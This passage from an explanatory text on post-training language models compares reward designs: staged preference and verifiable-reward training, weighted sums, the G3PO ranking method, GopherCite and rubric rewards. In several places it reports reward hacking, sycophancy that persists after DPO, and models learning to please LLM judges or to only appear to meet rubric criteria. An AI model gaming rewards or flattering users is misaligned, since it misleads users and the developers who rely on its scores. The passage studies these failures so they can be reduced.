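| ArenaHard, chat (win rate, %) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero could already read and recall facts about as well as R1. The later stages mainly improved its chat, raising its win rate on AlpacaEval from 25% to 88%. Stage 1 made the model much worse at mathematics and recall, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples, and the model needed the remaining stages to recover.

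Stage 4 raised the chat scores by 17 to 25 points, and the reading and recall scores went up too, so there was no sign of an alignment tax on these tests. However, the stage used both rewards, so the table can't show which one caused the gains. The chat gains may also be inflated. Language models judge both chat tests, and DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the preference pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so R1 may partly have learned to write answers that such judges score highly. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 also did well in human votes, sharing first place on Chatbot Arena with style control a week after its release. The SimpleQA row counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether R1 had become any more likely to say when it didn't know something.

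### Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a cleaner comparison because its preference and verifiable-reward stages don't overlap. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models of three sizes on demonstrations, then used DPO on synthetic preference pairs (354,192 across all skills), and finally trained on verifiable rewards for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The table shows how many points each of the last two stages added or removed.

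| Test | 8B: preference | 8B: verifiable | 70B: preference | 70B: verifiable | 405B: preference | 405B: verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | +1.2 | +0.1 | −3.1 | +0.2 | – | – |
| PopQA (recall) | 0.0 | −0.2 | −2.3 | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +9.3 | −1.1 | +12.2 | −0.3 | – | – |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | +21.1 | +1.0 | +23.3 | +0.2 | +19.4 | +1.6 |
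| MATH (mathematics) | +10.5 | +1.7 | +8.6 | +0.7 | −3.5 | +7.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | −5.9 | −1.7 | −5.4 | −0.7 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

The preference stage caused most of the changes in performance, both gains and losses. It greatly improved chat and made models less likely to endorse misconceptions. It also helped the two smaller models with mathematics, probably because some of the preference pairs were about mathematics. But it lowered safety scores at every size, and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 2 to 3 points on reading and recall. Some of that loss could be due to formatting, since Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to models that didn't follow the required answer format.

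The verifiable stage hardly affected reading, recall or chat, so it didn't appear to undo the preference training. But it also didn't restore what the 70-billion-parameter model had lost, because it had no reading questions to train on. When the reward did measure the lost skill, the verifiable stage could help a lot. The largest model lost 3.5 points on MATH in the preference stage, then gained 7.4 in the verifiable stage.

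OLMo 3, a later project from the same institute, provides evidence that preference training helps even when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follows it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the three training stages of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model: imitation of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two stronger models, then DPO on about 200,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning. To test the effect of DPO, the developers ran 1,000 steps of the same reinforcement learning on the model with and without it. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), starting from the DPO model consistently gave better results, although the model without DPO nearly caught up on tests such as AIME 2025. The benefit came from the contrast between winning and losing responses, since training the model to imitate only the winning ones lowered its scores on every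 test.

Side effects can also carry over from one stage to the next. Blank and colleagues measured sycophancy in OLMo 3 after DPO, and it persisted through the verifiable stage, whose reward didn't depend on how the model responded to a user's objections. Training in stages is the easiest way to combine the rewards, since developers can use a gold answer or a test where they have one and preference pairs elsewhere. But they can only rely on a later stage to fix problems that its own reward measures.

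### Adding the scores

If a question has a gold answer and the style of the response also matters, developers may want to apply both rewards to the same response. The obvious way is a weighted sum:

$$r=\alpha\,r_v+(1-\alpha)\,r_p$$

Here $r_v$ is the verifiable reward, $r_p$ is the preference score, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions this kind of linear combination as an option.

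A large enough preference score can outweigh correctness. The four responses in the table below have the same invented rewards as in the worked example near the start. Suppose GRPO samples each once and uses the plain sum of the two rewards, which is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to 0.5.

| Response | Correctness | Preference | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage from strict ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
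| Polished, correct | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.31 | 2 |
| Terse, correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.09 | 0.67 |
| Polished, wrong | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.26 | −0.67 |
| Abstention | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.49 | −2 |

Training on the sum of the two rewards encourages the polished wrong answer and slightly discourages the terse correct one. Giving correctness more than 1.5 times the weight of preference would put these four answers in the right order, but no fixed weight is safe for every question, because the scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model have no upper limit. A polished wrong answer to another question could score 4.

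The last column comes from ranking every correct response above every incorrect one and using the preference scores only to order responses within each group. A polished wrong answer therefore can't outrank a correct one.

### Correctness first, preference second

Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, turned this ordering into a training method. For each question, it works as follows:

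1. The model writes $G$ responses, eight in their experiments.
2. An automatic check marks each one as correct or incorrect, and a reward model scores it.
3. The method ranks the responses by correctness and then by score. Responses that tie on both share the average of their ranks.
4. It converts each rank $\rho_i$ into an advantage, evenly spaced from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst:

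$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

The update is otherwise the same as in GRPO. The "preference" score here comes from a *process reward model*, which scores the individual steps of the reasoning rather than predicting chat votes, so it should favour sound explanations more than charming ones.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models in three domains. The first was a demanding reading comprehension task, in which the model read a report of a clinical trial and judged whether flaws in the trial were likely to have biased its results. The other two were multiple-choice medical questions and mathematics. The table shows average accuracy.

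| Training signal | Risk of bias | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 57.7% | 62.7% | 37.4% |
| Process scores only, ranked | 54.7% | No usable result | 37.1% |
| Sum, equal weights | Not tested | Not tested | 37.5% |
| Sum, 80% weight on correctness | Not tested | Not tested | 39.5% |
| G3PO | 59.5% | 65.2% | 42.1% |

G3PO did best in all three columns, with the smallest gain on the reading task. (A specialised method that checks each step of the bias assessment automatically reached 60.8% there, but few tasks have steps that a program can check.)

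Pronesti and colleagues credit the gain to the strict priority of correctness, but their comparison makes this doubtful. If process scores run from 0 to 1, as their analysis assumes, then a sum with 80% of the weight on correctness gives every correct response at least 0.8 and every incorrect one at most 0.2. G3PO ranks responses in the same order. The remaining 2.6-point difference must come from something else, such as the even spacing of the advantages, or from chance, since each mathematics result comes from a single training run. Strict ordering should matter much more with an ordinary preference reward, whose scores have no upper limit, but the experiment didn't include one.

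G3PO also limited the damage from reward hacking without preventing it. When the researchers trained three times as long on mathematics, the model trained on the sum had its average process score rise from 0.65 to 0.91 and its average length from 410 to 981 tokens, while its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. With G3PO, the process score rose to 0.77 and the length to 740 tokens, and accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.6%.

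G3PO can reinforce wrong answers, a weakness that matters for question answering. Ranks are relative, so some responses in every group get a positive advantage unless all of them tie. If one response in eight is correct, the three highest-scored wrong answers get advantages of 1.43, 0.86 and 0.29. If all eight are wrong, the highest-scored one gets the maximum advantage of 2, whereas GRPO with a correctness reward would get no training signal from that group. On questions that a model can't answer, G3PO therefore trains it to give whichever wrong answer the reward model scores highest. Abstentions also count as incorrect, and they would rank last if the reward model scored them below the other incorrect responses.

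G3PO also depends completely on its checker. If an exact-match program rejects a correct answer because of its wording, that response ranks below every accepted one, no matter how good it is. In a weighted sum, a high preference score could partly make up for the checker's mistake. G3PO therefore suits tasks with reliable gold answers and a good reward model, especially when developers want better explanations without giving up accuracy.

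### Asking raters about the evidence

Many questions have no gold answer that a program can match, but people can still judge something more specific than which response they like. An early example is GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. The training worked roughly like this:

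1. The model received a question and documents from a web search, and wrote an answer with a word-for-word quotation as evidence.
2. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it, and chose between pairs of answers.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for reinforcement learning.

In the final evaluation, people judged the answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time on a sample from Natural Questions, and 67% of the time on a sample from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. When the system declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

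This is a task-specific reward model, like the one that did so badly in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but here the raters could see real evidence. The quotations had to match the source, so the model couldn't gain approval by inventing them. It could still choose a quotation that was misleading out of context, like the ones that made the robot Belphins sound like aliens, or one from a web page that was wrong. The DeepMind researchers warned about the second problem after testing the model on TruthfulQA.

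The other drawback is the cost of having people read the evidence for thousands of answers. Some newer methods avoid this by generating the judgements automatically. TrueBrief, for example, puts errors into the rejected summaries, but such errors may be more obvious than the ones a model makes naturally.

### Scoring answers against written criteria

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions in medicine and science. A language model writes a rubric for each question using a reference answer, a judge model checks which criteria a response meets, and GRPO uses the resulting score as the reward. At best, models trained this way scored about 30% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than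 models trained with a judge that gave a single overall mark.

Pronesti and colleagues used the medical questions from this work to check whether G3PO's gains carried over to open-ended answers. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 5 and a label such as "Essential" or "Optional". They had Claude Opus 5 check one criterion at a time and calculated

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{total weight of the criteria met}}{\text{total positive weight in the rubric}}$$

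G3PO scored 48.1%, compared with 45.4% for training on correctness alone. The model trained only on process scores got 19.1%. Unfinished responses, which counted as empty, may account for part of that low score, but it still shows how badly a model can do when it is trained on a learned reward without a check on the answer.

Because a rubric score is a weighted sum, it has the same problem as adding correctness to preference. Suppose a rubric for the question about African lakes gives 5 points for naming the right lake, 4 for citing the relevant sentence, 3 for comparing the lake with the next largest and 1 for being concise. An answer that names the wrong lake but meets the other three criteria scores 8 out of 13, while a bare "Lake Victoria" scores at most 6. A developer could fix this by counting the other criteria only if the answer meets the essential one, which amounts to the strict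 ordering that G3PO uses.

The wording of the criteria can also cause errors. Pronesti and colleagues found that most of the "pitfall" criteria in the released data describe avoiding an error, such as "Does not mention X", but have negative weights. Applied literally, these weights would subtract points from answers that avoid the error, so the researchers made them positive. As with an automatic check, anyone can read the criteria and find a mistake like this.

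Rubrics don't need a short gold answer or a person to rate every response, but someone has to make sure the criteria are right, and the judge has to apply them correctly. The judge is still a language model and, like the graders for FACTS Grounding, may pass many bad answers. A rubric can specify exactly what the judge should look for, which should reduce the influence of length and charm. But it doesn't give the judge the ability to recognise a subtle error, so a policy optimised hard enough could still learn to write answers that only appear to meet the criteria.
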